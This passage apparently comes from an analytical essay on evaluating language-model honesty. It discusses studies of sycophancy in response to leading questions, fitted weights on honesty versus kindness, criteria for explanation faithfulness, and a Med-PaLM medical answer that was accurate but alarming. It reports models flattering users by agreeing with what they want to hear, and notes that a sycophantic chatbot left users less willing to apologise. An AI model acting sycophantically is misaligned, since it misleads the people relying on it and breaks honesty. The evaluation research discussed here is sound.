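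But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more often, by 24 points on average. That statement is at least as much evidence of what the user wants to hear as "right?" is. The effect of "right?" also depends on the neutral question used. When that question was "Should I go with Luna?", old models resisted "right?" as well, and the difference between generations largely disappeared. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to particular wording and don't consistently discount leading questions. The study can't show how they came to do so, and because it allowed only yes or no, its results don't distinguish disagreement from a refusal to choose.

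### Whether the weights reveal an aim

Some set of weights will fit almost any series of choices better than the others, and the result depends on which aims the researchers included in the model. A weight of 0.8 on information therefore may not show what a speaker wants. Yoon and colleagues fitted several versions of their model to the same human choices. The table shows the weight on information in three of them.

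| Aims in the model | Speaker wants to be informative | Speaker wants to be informative and kind |
|---|---|---|
| Information, kindness and self-presentation | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Information and self-presentation | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Information and kindness | 0.82 | 0.54 |

In the first row, speakers gave information the same weight whether or not they also wanted to be kind, but in the last row, also wanting to be kind cut that weight by a third. Yoon and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the full version, since it explained the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best. But they could only compare the versions they had thought of, and adding a fourth aim might change the weights again. Murthy and colleagues accept that the aims in their study, which come from research on people, may not be the best ones for describing language models.

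A weight can also mislead readers about the behaviour it summarises. According to Liu and colleagues, training on human feedback made Llama 2 both more truthful and more helpful. Yet its λ rose from 0.56 to 0.68, which looks like a move away from honesty. The weight measures only the balance between the two values, so it can shift towards helpfulness even when honesty improves.

Dennett's standard, which Frankish applied to the chat game, offers a fairer test: we should attribute an aim to a model if doing so helps us predict what it will do. The weights Murthy and colleagues found have some predictive value. On choices the researchers had set aside, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. But those choices came from the same kinds of scenario as the rest, so the result shows that the weights summarise the models' behaviour in this task, not that they would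 predict behaviour in other tasks.

A harder test would be to fit the weights on cakes and then use them, unchanged, to predict what the model says about a business plan. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the weights might not carry over, because GPT models put more weight on honesty when recommending houses or restaurant meals than when guiding tourists to mushrooms. The researcher could also change the baker's situation so that she is entering the cake in a competition tomorrow and still has time to adjust the recipe. A speaker who wants her to be happy would then have a reason to be blunt, but a model that has only learned how polite people talk about cakes might still tell her it wasn't terrible.

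The evidence on sycophancy supports the same conclusion. A model with a stable desire to please, or to resist flattery, should respond similarly to "right?" and "I've settled on Luna", but the newer models respond in opposite ways. Parikh did find that models kept roughly the same order across the three wordings, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.56 between the first wording and the other two. So a score can reflect a lasting difference between two models without identifying a desire in either.

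### Grounds for choosing a criterion

Since the criteria can rank the same answers differently, an evaluator needs a reason for relying on one criterion over another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, consider a similar problem with explanations of a model's predictions. An explanation is supposed to be *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model behaved, but two tests of faithfulness can favor different explanations. One test checks whether the features named in the explanation are enough to support the prediction, and the other checks whether the prediction weakens without them.

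Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of such disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share an idea that leaves some details open, and fill in those details differently. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure and use instruments with different errors. More accurate instruments would help only in the last case. Shanklin and colleagues think that most tests of faithfulness disagree because they fill in the details differently, so evaluators have to argue for their choices. They propose three kinds of grounds:

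- **Explanatory** grounds concern the form of the explanation and what it is supposed to explain.
- **Institutional** grounds come from the rules that govern it.
- **Normative** grounds come from the purposes it serves.

When American lenders refuse someone credit, they must send a notice stating the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant's risk score is 4 points higher because she has both a short credit history and heavy borrowing on her credit cards, though neither would raise it alone. Missed payments add another 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would assign 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. But if the figure for her card borrowing is a mistake, correcting it would lower her score by 4 points, more than fixing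 either factor in the notice, and the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Splitting the points has an explanatory ground, since it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. The rules don't settle whether to split them, because lenders don't have to say how much each reason contributed. The notices also exist partly to help applicants find errors and improve their applications, which is a normative ground against splitting. Shanklin and colleagues don't think this ground provides a replacement method. If either of two factors were enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one alone wouldn't remove it, so a method that looked at one factor at a time would miss both.

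The same grounds can help someone choose a criterion for a chatbot's text, although Shanklin and colleagues discuss only explanations of predictions. Truthfulness and sincerity are separate requirements, so different verdicts on the same answer can both be correct. But a developer who promises an "honest" chatbot could mean that what it says is true, that it says what it believes, or that it doesn't mislead people with true statements.

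Visitors who ask the museum's chatbot about opening hours want to know whether the doors will be open, so an answer should settle that. The museum might also require anything it publishes about opening hours to match the official timetable, and the purpose is to save people a wasted journey. These are reasons to check answers against the timetable and to measure what readers believe afterwards, and the remark about the café would fail. They give little reason to test sincerity, because a visitor who finds the doors locked is no better off if the chatbot was sincere. Someone investigating whether the chatbot deceives people would have good reason to test it, because sincerity is the only criterion that distinguishes a lie from an honest mistake.

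### Accurate advice that a doctor would not give

The grounds can also point to something that none of the criteria measures. In *Texts can be accurate but still not appropriate*, Reiter (2023) describes showing a family doctor some answers from Med-PaLM, Google's medical model. One answer, about how to know if ear pain is serious, listed infections and earwax, and added that ear pain can also be a sign of a brain tumour or a stroke. It advised seeing a doctor if severe pain lasted more than a few days or came with symptoms such as dizziness or facial weakness.

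The doctor told Reiter that she would never mention tumours or strokes in this context, because it would frighten patients, nearly always needlessly. A panel of clinicians had rated Med-PaLM's answers on 12 criteria, but only one covered her objection, and it combined inappropriate content with incorrect content. Reiter had usually assumed that content was acceptable if it was accurate and left out nothing important. He concluded from this case that he was wrong.

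Med-PaLM's answer has some merit, because the user asked when ear pain is serious, and that question invites a list of serious causes. The doctor's case is normative and rests on the purpose of the advice, which is to get the right people to a doctor without alarming everyone else. She was happy to tell patients to come in if their symptoms persisted or got worse. If patients would do the same thing whether or not the answer mentions a tumour, mentioning it adds information and causes distress without improving any decision.

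This depends on patients doing the same thing either way. Someone whose face has gone weak on one side might wait until morning if nothing in the answer suggested a stroke. A doctor can ask about such symptoms before deciding what to say, while a chatbot may have only a one-line question to go on. One doctor's opinion can't settle how often patients would delay, but researchers could run a trial that gives patients one version or the other and record how anxious they became and how soon those with warning signs sought help.

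Asking patients which answer they preferred would not be enough, because the people who discussed their conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot preferred it and came away less willing to apologise.
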